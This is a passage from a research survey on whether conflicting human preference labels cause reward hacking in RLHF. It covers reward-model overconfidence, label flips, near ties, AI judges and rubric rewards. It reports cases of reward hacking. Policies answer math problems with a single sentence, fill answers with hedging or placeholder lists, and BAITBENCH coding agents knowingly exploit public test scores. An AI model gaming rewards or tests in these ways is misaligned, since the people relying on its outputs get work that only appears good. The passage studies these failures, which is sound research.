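The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar responses alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a significant preference. If the means are equal and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, about 90 percent of people call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, only 13 percent call it a tie, and 62 percent significantly prefer one response, split equally between the two.

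Training adjusts the predictions to match the votes on each pair. Zhang and colleagues flag a pair as contested when its predicted means are close together relative to their standard deviations. Another version, for HelpSteer2, predicts how many people would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s. The AUROC of these models ranged from 0.58 to 0.65, so they detect disagreement better than chance but miss much of it. The mean-and-variance model ranked responses about as accurately as ordinary reward models. Developers could therefore use such models to flag contested pairs without paying several people to label every pair.

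Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used disagreement to improve an ordinary reward model with a single score. Their method ranks pairs by how strongly people seem to prefer the winner, and trains the model to give higher-ranked pairs larger margins. For two pairs with margins s₁ and s₂, where raters agreed more on the first, training maximizes

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

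This comes to 0.49 when the margin is 2 for the agreed pair and 1 for the split pair, and to 0.22 when the margins are swapped. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.64 in both cases because it treats the pairs separately.

On MultiPref, measuring preference strength by agreement among the four raters raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of unfamiliar pairs, by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30 percent fewer training pairs. Using each rater's own statement of a slight or clear preference instead gave a gain of 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times helped little, perhaps because raters also had to answer other questions about each pair.

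Even random rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref, so part of the gain there came from the method reducing overfitting. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, which suggests that agreement between raters carries useful information that is lost in a single label. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language-model policy with these reward models, so their results don't show whether the more accurate models are harder to exploit.

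### AI judges

AI judges, which often supply the gold reward in studies of hacking, also tend to pick a winner on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that could declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.1 percent of pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8 percent of those on which they diverged. Where raters had strong preferences on both sides, it picked a winner 76 percent of the time. It did so for only 42.6 percent of the pairs that most raters had called ties, so it could identify some near ties but did not treat disagreement as a tie. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often for diverging pairs (57.3 percent) than for agreed pairs (64.6 percent), but the rate for strongly contested pairs was 65 percent.

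When raters disagreed about whether the system should have complied with a request, the judge preferred the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Among refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that said only that the system could not comply. On ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, and those that asked a clarifying question scored 6.9.

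Zhang and colleagues found the same preferences in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. They read the 50 prompts that a distributional model identified as most divisive. On 21 of them, some systems complied and others did not, and the judge always scored the complying response higher. If such a judge supplied the gold reward, a policy that learned to ask clarifying questions could seem to get worse.

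### From overconfidence to exploitation

An overconfident margin on a split pair overstates the size of a preference but may still have the right direction. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the longer of two answers, but a reward model gives it a 79 percent chance of winning, which is the average that the majority-trained Bradley-Terry model gave agreed pairs. With a KL penalty of λ = 1, training then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 3.8, instead of the 1.5 that would match the 60 percent preference.

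This overconfidence leads to reward hacking only if the policy can keep raising its score after its answers stop improving. If the reward model rewards length itself, the policy may go on to write 2,000 words about necklaces. But a reward model could be just as overconfident that 356 words are better than 53 and still have learned that 2,000 are too many, so the policy would gain nothing by writing that much. Measurements on fixed pairs of answers cannot distinguish these cases.

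## Whether conflicting training labels cause more reward hacking

To test whether conflict itself causes hacking, rather than something that accompanies it, such as poor coverage, researchers have to change the training labels, retrain the reward model and the policy, and compare the results. They have flipped labels at random, selected pairs by how clearly one output wins, and added pairs of equally good answers whose labels all favour the same style. Random flips add conflict without changing the prompts or outputs, but they imitate careless raters rather than raters with different tastes.

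### Random flips

Suppose a random share f of the labels is wrong. If a share p of raters prefers the first output, that output wins in a share p′ of the labels:

p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f.

A flip rate of 25 percent reduces a 90 percent preference to 70 percent and the best-fitting margin from 2.2 to 0.85. An even split stays even, and no preference reverses while the flip rate is below 50 percent. A reward model that learned these shares would still score the better output higher in every pair.

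Developers sometimes produce the same effect on purpose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe label smoothing, a remedy for overconfidence that replaces the loss on each pair with

(1 − α) × loss on the recorded label + α × loss on the opposite label.

This is exactly the average loss under random flips at rate α. Most of the harm from flips must therefore come from something other than smaller margins. The most likely cause is that a network trained on a limited number of labels learns some of the individual mistakes.

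Random flips also make each label less informative. If a quarter of labels are wrong, developers need four times as many to estimate the original margin equally well when people are almost evenly split, and about nine times as many when 90 percent of people agree. Random noise therefore removes more information from pairs where people agree.

Random label flips favour no feature, but they can make an existing bias easier to exploit because they shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. In the earlier example of raters who choose the longer answer in 60 percent of near ties, flipping 25 percent of the labels cuts the margin for 100 extra words from 0.41 to 0.20. The margin for a clear difference in quality, which 95 percent of raters recognize, falls from 2.9 to 0.97. If the length bonus is linear, a policy then needs about 480 extra words to outweigh that difference, instead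 of about 730.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of randomly flipping labels in an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues', with a gold reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues trained some proxy reward models on these labels and others on a copy with 25 percent of the labels flipped. Each proxy made five passes over the data, which gave it repeated chances to memorize wrong labels. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, all small by current standards.

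With clean labels, they found over-optimization hard to observe under best-of-n selection, even at n = 12,500, so they used noisy labels to make it easier to observe. Some individual proxies trained on clean labels still over-optimized. When they selected responses by the average score of five proxies, over-optimization appeared only with noisy labels. Averaging cancels errors that differ between proxies, so the remaining errors were probably common to all five, which had trained on the same flipped labels.

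They also used reinforcement learning and tracked how much the five proxies disagreed about the policy's outputs. The variance of the proxies' scores started much higher with noisy labels. As the policy was optimized against the average score, the variance grew by similar factors, almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. This fits the idea that noise makes errors larger from the start and that optimization then magnifies them about as much as it would with clean labels. With 25 percent noise and a single proxy, preventing over-optimization required a KL penalty weight of 0.2, which reduced the gold reward considerably.

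Coste and colleagues repeated both methods with 35 percent noise, mainly to check that ensembles still helped. They don't report how much over-optimization increased as noise rose from 25 to 35 percent.

These are the most direct results on whether wrong labels cause over-optimization, and they agree with the finding in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that 25 percent noise made hacking more pronounced. But Coste and colleagues measured gold reward over all prompts together and spread their flips evenly, so the experiment had no contested prompts on which hacking could concentrate. One of their example prompts asks for the airport closest to Seattle, and people would hardly disagree about what that means. A policy trained against a single proxy named the right airport and then repeated over and over that it was a major hub.

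Coste and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25 percent because human annotators typically agree 60 to 75 percent of the time, but an agreement rate differs from an error rate. Two raters who each err independently 25 percent of the time agree on 62.5 percent of pairs, while 75 percent agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15 percent. A flip rate of 35 percent would imply only 54.5 percent agreement. The experiments therefore simulate rather careless raters. They also reverse clear preferences as often as close ones, whereas under the Bradley-Terry formula people disagree mostly about close pairs.

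The damage from flipped labels also depends on the dataset. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped 20 or 40 percent of the labels in three public datasets and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each version. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs come from outside the training data.

| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
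|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Accuracy fell by 23 points on Skywork-Reward, whose pairs were strictly curated, but by only two on HH-RLHF, which already contains many doubtful labels. Added noise may matter less where the labels are already poor, though the datasets differ in other ways too. Policies changed little at the lower rate, with 20 percent of labels flipped. A policy trained by direct preference optimization won 83.5 percent of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, down from 86 percent, and 69.5 percent on harmlessness prompts, down from 71 percent, with ties counted as half a win. Zhang, Jing and colleagues compared finished policies and did not track proxy reward against gold reward, so a lower win rate could reflect weaker learning rather than more hacking.

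### Selecting pairs by agreement

If conflicting labels cause reward hacking, a developer could try leaving out the pairs that divide raters. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a version of this on summaries of Reddit posts, with several votes for each pair. In one pair, 22 raters split evenly between the two summaries, and in another all 22 chose the same summary.

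Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range of agreement, and one was drawn at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons. Accuracy was clearly worst with the low-agreement set and best with the balanced set. The table shows the rank correlations between the reward models' scores and expert ratings of news article summaries. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

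| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

They then used each reward model to train a small T5 model to write summaries, and measured ROUGE, the overlap in wording with a reference summary. The balanced set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. With the high-agreement set, two of the three ROUGE measures did not improve, even though the reward model trained on it had ranked summaries well.

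Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree most when one summary is obviously better, and that a reward model can learn to recognize such pairs from superficial features. If so, removing every contested pair could make a reward model easier to exploit. Their evidence is thin. The random and balanced sets had similar mixes of agreement, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, so much of the difference between sets may be chance. They did not measure hacking, either overall or on contested prompts. They say the policies eventually overfitted, but ROUGE alone can't show whether the reward score was still rising then.

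The low-agreement set also confounds conflict between raters with closeness in quality between summaries. A pair that splits 22 raters evenly may consist of two equally good summaries. Its label is then nearly random and gives the reward model little information about quality. Poor results from training on such pairs show that they are uninformative, but not that they lead the policy towards bad outputs when mixed with better data.

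Wang, Zheng and colleagues used ten reward models to identify doubtful pairs. A reward model trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest average margins across the ten models did worse than chance on held-out pairs. Flipping the labels of those pairs made them useful for training, which supports the view that many of the original labels were wrong.

The researchers then trained policies with several versions of the reward model and no KL penalty. The policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply and erratically late in training with the original labels, but rose steadily when they flipped or smoothed the labels of the suspect pairs. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the wording is, also fluctuated less with the changed labels. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with these labels clearly better on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but only slightly better on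 ordinary requests.

One would expect divergence to rise sharply if a policy had found an exploit, but Huang and colleagues' results showed that divergence does not measure harm. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report no curve of gold reward for these runs, and they pool the results for all prompts of each type. The flipped labels also had fewer mistakes than the originals, so the policies could have improved because the reward model had learned better preferences.

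Zhang, Jing and colleagues sorted pairs by how a reward model's loss on them changed over repeated passes through the data. They called pairs robust if the loss was low, non-robust if it stayed high and the model's prediction usually contradicted the label, and ambiguous if the loss varied widely and predictions were close to chance. They trained reward models on half-sized subsets of each kind and used those models to train policies. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers, and the table gives the share of comparisons each policy won minus the share it lost.

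| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | +19.1 points | +46.6 points |
| Full dataset | +7.0 points | +19.6 points |
| Non-robust | −9.7 points | +14.0 points |
| Ambiguous | −22.1 points | +5.3 points |

Ambiguous pairs did more damage than pairs whose labels were probably wrong. This does not clearly support the contested-label view, because no panel of raters voted on the pairs. Zhang, Jing and colleagues inspected the ambiguous pairs and found many in which people would struggle to tell the two responses apart, which suggests near ties. Pairs that divide people by taste may well have been classed as robust. Reward models often give large margins to pairs that split raters, so a method that looks for uncertain predictions will miss many of them.

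Their remedy, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its loss is low, and the other model trains on them. The method also orders the data from large margins to small ones. With 40 percent of the HH-RLHF training labels flipped, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.4 to 74.4 percent. Without added flips, the gain was slightly larger, from 66.5 to 77.6 percent.

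A version that only reordered the data and discarded nothing reached 73.7 percent without added flips and 71.5 percent with 40 percent of labels flipped. Roughly two thirds of the gain came from the order of training, so the gain does not by itself show that the original data contained a great deal of noise. The filter also makes mistakes. When 40 percent of labels were flipped, the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss included some that were correctly labelled, though 83 percent had flipped labels. In the policy experiments, the researchers compared quality, not hacking, and did not report contested prompts separately.

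SelectiveRM, the filter from Pan and colleagues, chooses which labels to discard by optimal transport, a way of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. It matches labelled outputs with the reward model's predictions, at a cost of

distance in meaning between the outputs + difference between the label and the predicted score.

The method has to match only a fraction κ of the data, and it leaves out the labels that are hardest to match. In a small synthetic example, it excluded every wrong label at κ = 0.6. The paper also proves an upper limit on the reward model's error, but only for the outputs that the method keeps. If most of the excluded labels come from contested prompts, the proof does not limit the error there, although the policy may still earn rewards on those prompts. The policy experiments compared final safety scores and did not test this possibility.

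### Near ties labelled in one direction

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a reward model scores equally good answers differently. One prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8.

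The paper measures two properties of a reward model. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer scores higher, and specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by at most a tenth of the spread for that prompt. On a set of prompts with several correct answers, four public reward models had a discriminative ability of 93 to 99 percent but a specificity of only 35 to 45 percent. The usual accuracy tests mostly measure discriminative ability, so they barely detect low specificity.

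Viswanathan and colleagues explain the combination with a simple formula for the score:

score = s × quality + d + bias.

Quality takes whole-number values, s is the gap in score between adjacent levels, and d is a constant for the prompt. If the bias always lies between −s/2 and s/2, a better answer always scores higher. But if the bias is spread evenly over that range, 81 percent of pairs of equally good answers differ in score by more than a tenth of s. A policy that already gives correct answers can raise its score only through the bias.

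In this model, however, optimizing for the bias never makes answers worse. The bias is too small to make a bad answer score higher than a good one, so the highest-scoring answer is always among the best. Quality can fall only if the bias grows large enough to reverse that order, for instance because the policy repeats a rewarded feature far more often than any answer in the training data did.

The researchers then built a reward model with a known bias. They used prompts with precise instructions, so that a program could check whether a response followed them, and collected correct and incorrect responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some responses were confident, and others hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most training pairs contained a correct response and an incorrect one in the same tone. In the remaining 10 or 20 percent, both responses were correct or both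 were incorrect, and the label always favoured the hedged one.

They trained policies with these reward models, using group relative policy optimization, and repeated each run three times. Correctness rose at first and then fell. With 20 percent tilted pairs, the policies increasingly gave up correctness for hedging. With 10 percent, correctness still declined, but the policies did not obviously over-optimize for hedging. Early in one of the 20 percent runs, the policy answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112, it was inserting "possibly" throughout its explanation.

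The training data never compared a confident correct response with a hedged incorrect one, so the reward model had no direct evidence of how much hedging should count relative to correctness. The data also contained no labels against hedging. An answer can hedge many times but be correct only once, so if the model learned to reward each hedging word a quarter as much as correctness, five hedging words would outweigh a correct answer.

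To reduce the effect, Viswanathan and colleagues merged scores that were too close to tell apart. They scored each response four more times while randomly switching off 2 percent of the reward model's units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They used the variation to estimate the probability that two responses deserved nearly the same score, and grouped responses when that probability was high. Every response in a group received the same whole-number reward, set by the group's rank. The method made training take about 15 percent longer.

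Policies trained on the merged scores hedged less and kept more of their correctness. In the riddle example, the policy had settled on an answer with little hedging by step 64. Ranks also compress extreme scores, which could reduce hacking even without merging near ties. Another set of policies, trained on scores with the extremes clipped, partially tested this explanation. Clipping worked well when 10 percent of pairs were tilted but failed badly at 20 percent, so limiting extreme scores was not enough.

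Merging can also erase real differences. On the prompts with several correct answers, merging raised Skywork V1's specificity from 42.4 to 52.5 percent but lowered its discriminative ability from 99.2 to 97.4 percent. For GRM, another of the four reward models, specificity rose from 41.4 to 78.5 percent, but discriminative ability fell from 97 to 82.6 percent.

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained policies with the four public reward models, whose biases they had not planted. Before training, the Llama policy solved 47.2 percent of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Training with a weak KL penalty lowered this to 39.5 percent with GRM's original scores and 45.9 percent with merged scores. Across all reward models, penalties and benchmarks, merging improved 10 of 24 results by more than a standard deviation and caused no significant decline. But this is a weak test, because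 each setting had only three runs. With Skywork V2 and a stronger penalty, one run failed and merging lowered average accuracy on MATH from 51.6 to 33.4 percent. This decline did not count as significant because the runs varied so much.

The hedging experiment measured reward hacking properly, because a program checked correctness while the policy optimized the reward. However, the result is an aggregate over all prompts, and there were no raters to disagree about any of them. The labels on the tilted pairs were perfectly consistent. The experiment therefore shows that near ties can cause reward hacking when their labels lean towards one feature, but it doesn't show that split votes cause it.

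Split votes would have limited the bonus for hedging. If 60 percent of raters had preferred the hedged response and the reward model had learned from every vote, the best-fitting margin between the two responses' rewards would have been about 0.4, whereas with unanimous labels it would have had no upper limit.

Keeping only the majority label removes much of this protection. If each pair has the same 60 percent lean toward the hedged response, that response wins about 68 percent of majority votes with five raters, and the best-fitting margin rises to about 0.8. With 25 raters, it wins about 85 percent, and the margin rises to about 1.7. A developer who hires more raters to settle disputed pairs and then discards the minority votes could turn a slight preference for hedging into a strong incentive to hedge.

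## Whether people disagree about the outputs that exploit a reward model

If optimization amplifies features that divide raters, people should also disagree about the final outputs. But they might instead agree. They might reject those outputs almost unanimously, or even accept them, as many raters in Wen and colleagues' study did when a trained model defended a wrong answer.

A policy's win rate limits how much people can disagree about its outputs. Let w be the share of votes that the policy's outputs win against outputs from another source, averaged over prompts. Two independent raters then disagree on at most a share 2w(1 − w) of output pairs. If a policy wins 10 percent of votes, they disagree on at most 18 percent of pairs. A win rate of 50 percent sets no useful limit, because raters may split evenly on every prompt, or they may agree completely on each prompt and favour the policy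 on half of them.

### Over-optimized summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts. After correcting for length, labellers still preferred the largest policy's summaries to those written by the posters about 65 percent of the time. With much more optimization against a fixed reward model, labellers preferred the summaries less often, even though the reward model predicted further gains. An average preference doesn't show how labellers split over individual summaries, but if the win rate is low enough, they can't have disagreed much.

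Stiennon and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which the labellers preferred summaries that copied from the source, and the policy learned to copy heavily. Its summaries met the labellers' standard, but the researchers considered them fairly poor. Counting conflicting votes among the labellers could easily have missed this problem, because the disagreement was between the labellers and the researchers.

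To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues gave their own labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. These labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

Agreement depended heavily on where the two summaries came from. Gooding and Mansoor report that two researchers agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, in which both summaries were samples from a single trained policy. They agreed about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, in which one summary came from a model without reinforcement learning and the other from the post's author. If every pair of a given kind divided people in the same proportion, these rates would correspond to majorities of 77 and 89 percent, or margins of about 1.2 and 2.1.

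Two samples from one policy probably resemble each other even before training, so the lower figure may not be a sign that optimization creates near ties. To show that training brought the summaries closer together, a researcher would need the same figure for pairs from the untrained policy.

Agreement rose to about 95 percent when the researchers discussed the comparisons. Lasting differences of taste would have survived the discussion, so unless some researchers gave way, most of their disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked something or because they lacked a common standard.

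### Hacked answers that experts recognize

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, asked people directly whether individual answers were hacked while studying energy loss, a signal inside the policy. Energy loss is how much the sum of the absolute values of the activations falls from the final layer's input to its output. In four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, energy loss rose during reinforcement learning, and it rose most on hacked answers.

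Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers in general dialogue, giving it a description of common faults. Two experts then checked 200 answers for excessive repetition, excessive caution and departures from what the user wanted. GPT-4's judgments matched theirs in 97.5 percent of cases.

When the experts disagreed about an answer, they reconsidered it until they reached a consensus. Miao and colleagues don't report how often the experts disagreed at first, or how many answers in the sample were hacked. A match of 97.5 percent leaves five errors. If 100 answers were hacked, five errors would hardly matter, but if only ten were, GPT-4 could have missed half of them. The task was also easier than judging which answer is better. Two people can agree that an answer is repetitive and still disagree about whether it is better than a terse one.

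GPT-4 could not reliably identify hacked summaries from simple instructions, so Miao and colleagues used InfoRM, a reward model from their earlier work that limits how much information about an answer its internal representation can hold. They had found that hacked answers appear as outliers in this representation space. InfoRM's classifications matched the experts' consensus on 95 percent of 200 summaries of Reddit posts. The experts looked for summaries that were wordy, included irrelevant material or merely repeated the post.

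The InfoRM result favours the view that policies exploit unfamiliar outputs and suggests that people can often recognize such outputs as faulty. However, the published plots show how far answers are from the starting model's answers, not how far they are from the preference data.

Miao and colleagues also found that answers with very high energy loss depended less on the prompt. They measured this by removing the preceding conversation and checking how much harder the answer became to predict. Most readers will see that an answer that would fit almost any conversation fails to address this one, even if they would disagree about the ideal answer. There is therefore no obvious reason for this kind of hacking to concentrate on contested prompts.

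People will disagree most about a hack that only some of them notice. Suppose a share q of raters sees the fault and rejects the output, while the rest accept it. Two raters then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 9.5 percent when q is 0.95, 50 percent when q is 0.5, and 9.5 percent again when q is 0.05. As a policy gets better at hiding a fault, conflict about its outputs first rises and then falls. Low conflict can mean that nearly all raters notice the hack or that almost none do.

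### How training can produce near ties

Conflict can also grow during training because a policy's outputs become more alike in quality. In a hypothetical case, the starting policy's outputs for one prompt have ranks spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the reward equals the rank. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ then multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(rank / λ). With λ = 0.1, training raises the average rank from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the average difference in rank between two outputs from 0.33 to 0.10.

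As the range narrows, errors of the same size affect the outcome more, as they do among near ties. A reward model can therefore become less useful during training even if its errors don't grow.

This narrowing depends on quality having a ceiling. If quality were normally distributed and reward equaled quality, the same kind of training would raise the average and leave the spread unchanged. Summaries of short posts probably have a ceiling, since a summary can hardly be better than complete, accurate and clear, but stories may not have one.

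People can agree that a policy has gone wrong even when they are almost evenly split on which of its current outputs is better. Suppose that training gives every output the same fault, which lowers its quality by 3 units, and that the outputs otherwise vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. About 95 percent of raters would prefer a typical output from before training to a typical one from after it. But two outputs from after training typically differ by only 0.34 units, so about 58 percent of raters would prefer the better one.

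A developer who collected labels only on pairs of new outputs would get many conflicting labels, but they wouldn't reveal the fault, because both outputs in every pair would have it. Stiennon and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing the summaries for comparison from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the posts' authors.

### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

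*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimization comes mainly from errors at the top of the reward scale. The paper assumes that the true ranks of the starting policy's outputs are evenly spread, and that the reward model's scores are too, though the model may order the outputs differently. The trained policy's average true rank is then a weighted average in which an output whose score has rank u gets a weight proportional to exp(u / λ). With λ = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63 percent of the weight, and errors in the lower half hardly affect the average.

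According to the paper, the reward model's main failure is that it does not separate excellent responses from merely great ones. If so, the errors that matter most occur where raters are also likely to disagree. But the formula gives weight to outputs that score highly, whether or not they are good. The table applies the formula to two errors.

| Reward model | Average true rank, λ = 0.1 | Average true rank, λ = 0.01 |
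|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Worst hundredth scored above all others | 0.81 | 0.37 |

If a reward model reverses the order of the best tenth of outputs, the policy loses some possible improvement but still writes outputs at about the 90th percentile, however hard it optimizes. Percentile ranks can understate this loss when the very best outputs are far better than the rest, as a correct proof is far better than a nearly correct one. Even then, the error can't make the policy worse than its starting point. By contrast, quality collapses when a few terrible outputs receive the top scores, and people would easily agree that those outputs are bad.

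In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and served as the reference judge. The initial rubrics picked the judge's preferred response in 66.2 percent of pairs from a weaker model and 40.3 percent of pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted a tied rubric score as a mistake, so the rubrics didn't necessarily favour the worse response in most of the stronger model's pairs. Still, the same criteria separated good responses less well than poor ones, as one would expect if improvement produces near ties.

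They then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of strong responses and had it add criteria to the rubric to distinguish them. With four pairs per prompt, accuracy on the stronger model's responses rose to 49.2 percent. In medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on rubrics refined with several varied pairs held their quality for much longer.

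Greater accuracy on strong responses doesn't fully explain the improvement. Choosing the four pairs from a more diverse set of models lowered that accuracy slightly, to 47.9 percent, but raised the trained policy's win rate on medical questions from 31.4 to 34.4 percent. More varied examples may have exposed faults that the accuracy test did not contain.

One medical case also shows why responses with equal rewards may not be equal in experts' judgment. Two responses about a patient with serious symptoms received the same score until the rubric included a criterion that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis. Only one response met it. The tie came from a gap in the rubric, and physicians might well have agreed from the start on which response was better.

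### Hacking without human comparisons

Hacking can be studied without human comparisons of outputs by using rubric rewards, which aren't trained on them. In *Rubric Dropout*, a cheap AI judge decided which written criteria each answer met, and a stronger judge from another developer checked the same answers. On medical questions, the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 points as the stronger judge's score peaked and then declined.

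The judges disagreed almost entirely in one direction. Late in training, the weaker judge gave credit where the stronger one did not on about 40 percent of medical criteria. At the last checkpoint, the reverse happened on no more than 3.1 percent. Criteria that were merely hard to apply would probably have produced more errors in both directions. The policy had apparently learned to satisfy a lenient judge. Its late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science questions every answer ran to the length limit. No human raters judged these answers, but few people would probably defend them.

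The AI judge may have learned from human preferences, so disagreement among people could still have affected how lenient it was. Rewards that measure correctness provide clearer cases, because whether an output is good depends less on taste.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With one of Skywork's reward models, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With one of Qwen's, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

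The Qwen reward model checks for the first mistake in a solution, and Tiwari and colleagues used the score of the worst step as the reward for the whole solution. The policy learned to avoid mistakes by doing no mathematics. It answered every problem with one sentence, a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. Everyone who wanted a solution would agree that this answer fails to give one.

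The policy trained against Skywork's model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. They attribute this drop, 43 percent of the total gain from training, to style. Little of the other 57 percent came from correct solutions, given how few problems the policy solved. The problems were probably too hard for such a small policy, which left it few ways to raise its reward by solving them.

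*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents prediction tasks that a program scored on a public test set, so the score involved no judgment. In one task, many rows came from the same source, and an agent could look up that source's typical value in the training data instead of predicting each row's value from the other variables. This improved the public score but failed on a hidden test set with new sources. Two AI judges classified 57.1 percent of runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as reward hacking. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent.

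The agents' records suggest the shortcuts were not subtle. For six of the seven models, at least 88 percent of the runs both judges classified as hacking contained some sign of awareness, such as naming the shortcut or questioning its validity. Prasad and colleagues did not train the agents on these tasks, so the results show a tendency the models already had. Human preference labels may have helped form that tendency, but they did not contribute to the score the agents exploited.

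These cases, like Gao and colleagues' runs with perfectly consistent labels, show that hacking can happen without disagreement among raters. Conflicting labels can still do harm, because a reward model trained on human comparisons can have the weaknesses of these other rewards as well as its own.

### Vague and clear criteria

In rubric training, a vague criterion can produce different verdicts on the same answer, much as human raters can disagree. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that generic criteria such as "well-organized" are easy to exploit because they recur across prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy list can earn the reward for organization whatever the question.

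The paper tests a remedy that leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always available to exploit. With about half of the criteria left out, the stronger judge accepted 44.0 percent of the medical criteria on context-awareness, up from 31.3 percent, but only 35.9 percent of those on communication, up from 35.4 percent. The paper concludes that ordinary training had favored shortcuts over demanding, prompt-specific content.

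This is indirect evidence for the suspicion about vague criteria, because the figures show which qualities the policy had neglected rather than which criteria it had exploited. A direct test would have several people apply each criterion to the same answers, use their disagreement to measure vagueness, and check whether the cheap judge's undeserved credit grew fastest on the vaguest criteria.

A method that gave more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers received differing verdicts scored 27.0 percent with the stronger judge, compared with 28.2 percent for ordinary rubric training. This result is not evidence about whether people disagree, because the verdicts differed as a result of some answers meeting the criterion and others not. A clear criterion, such as naming the right drug, can produce just as much variation.

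Policies can exploit clear criteria too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria for 500 prompts. Among criteria that reward including something, training raised the share satisfied from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. Among those that reward avoiding something, the share fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Even when a criterion unambiguously requires a particular fact, a policy can meet it by adding the fact to an answer full of errors that no criterion penalizes.

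In *BAITBENCH*, hacking was least common on the task where the judges agreed least. The labels in this task were coin flips, so an agent could beat chance only by fitting the public answers. The judges classified 16.3 percent of these runs as hacking, compared with 82.5 and 72.5 percent on the other two tasks. The kappa for the two judges was 0.52.

Three tasks are too few to establish a relationship, and the low kappa makes the judges' disagreement look larger than it was. One judge flagged 11.7 percent of the runs and the other flagged 21.0 percent, and at those rates a kappa of 0.52 corresponds to about 87 percent raw agreement. The measured hacking rate was also lower because the judges were instructed to count reading the test labels as hacking only if the submitted solution used the labels.

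### Measuring conflict and hacking on the same prompts

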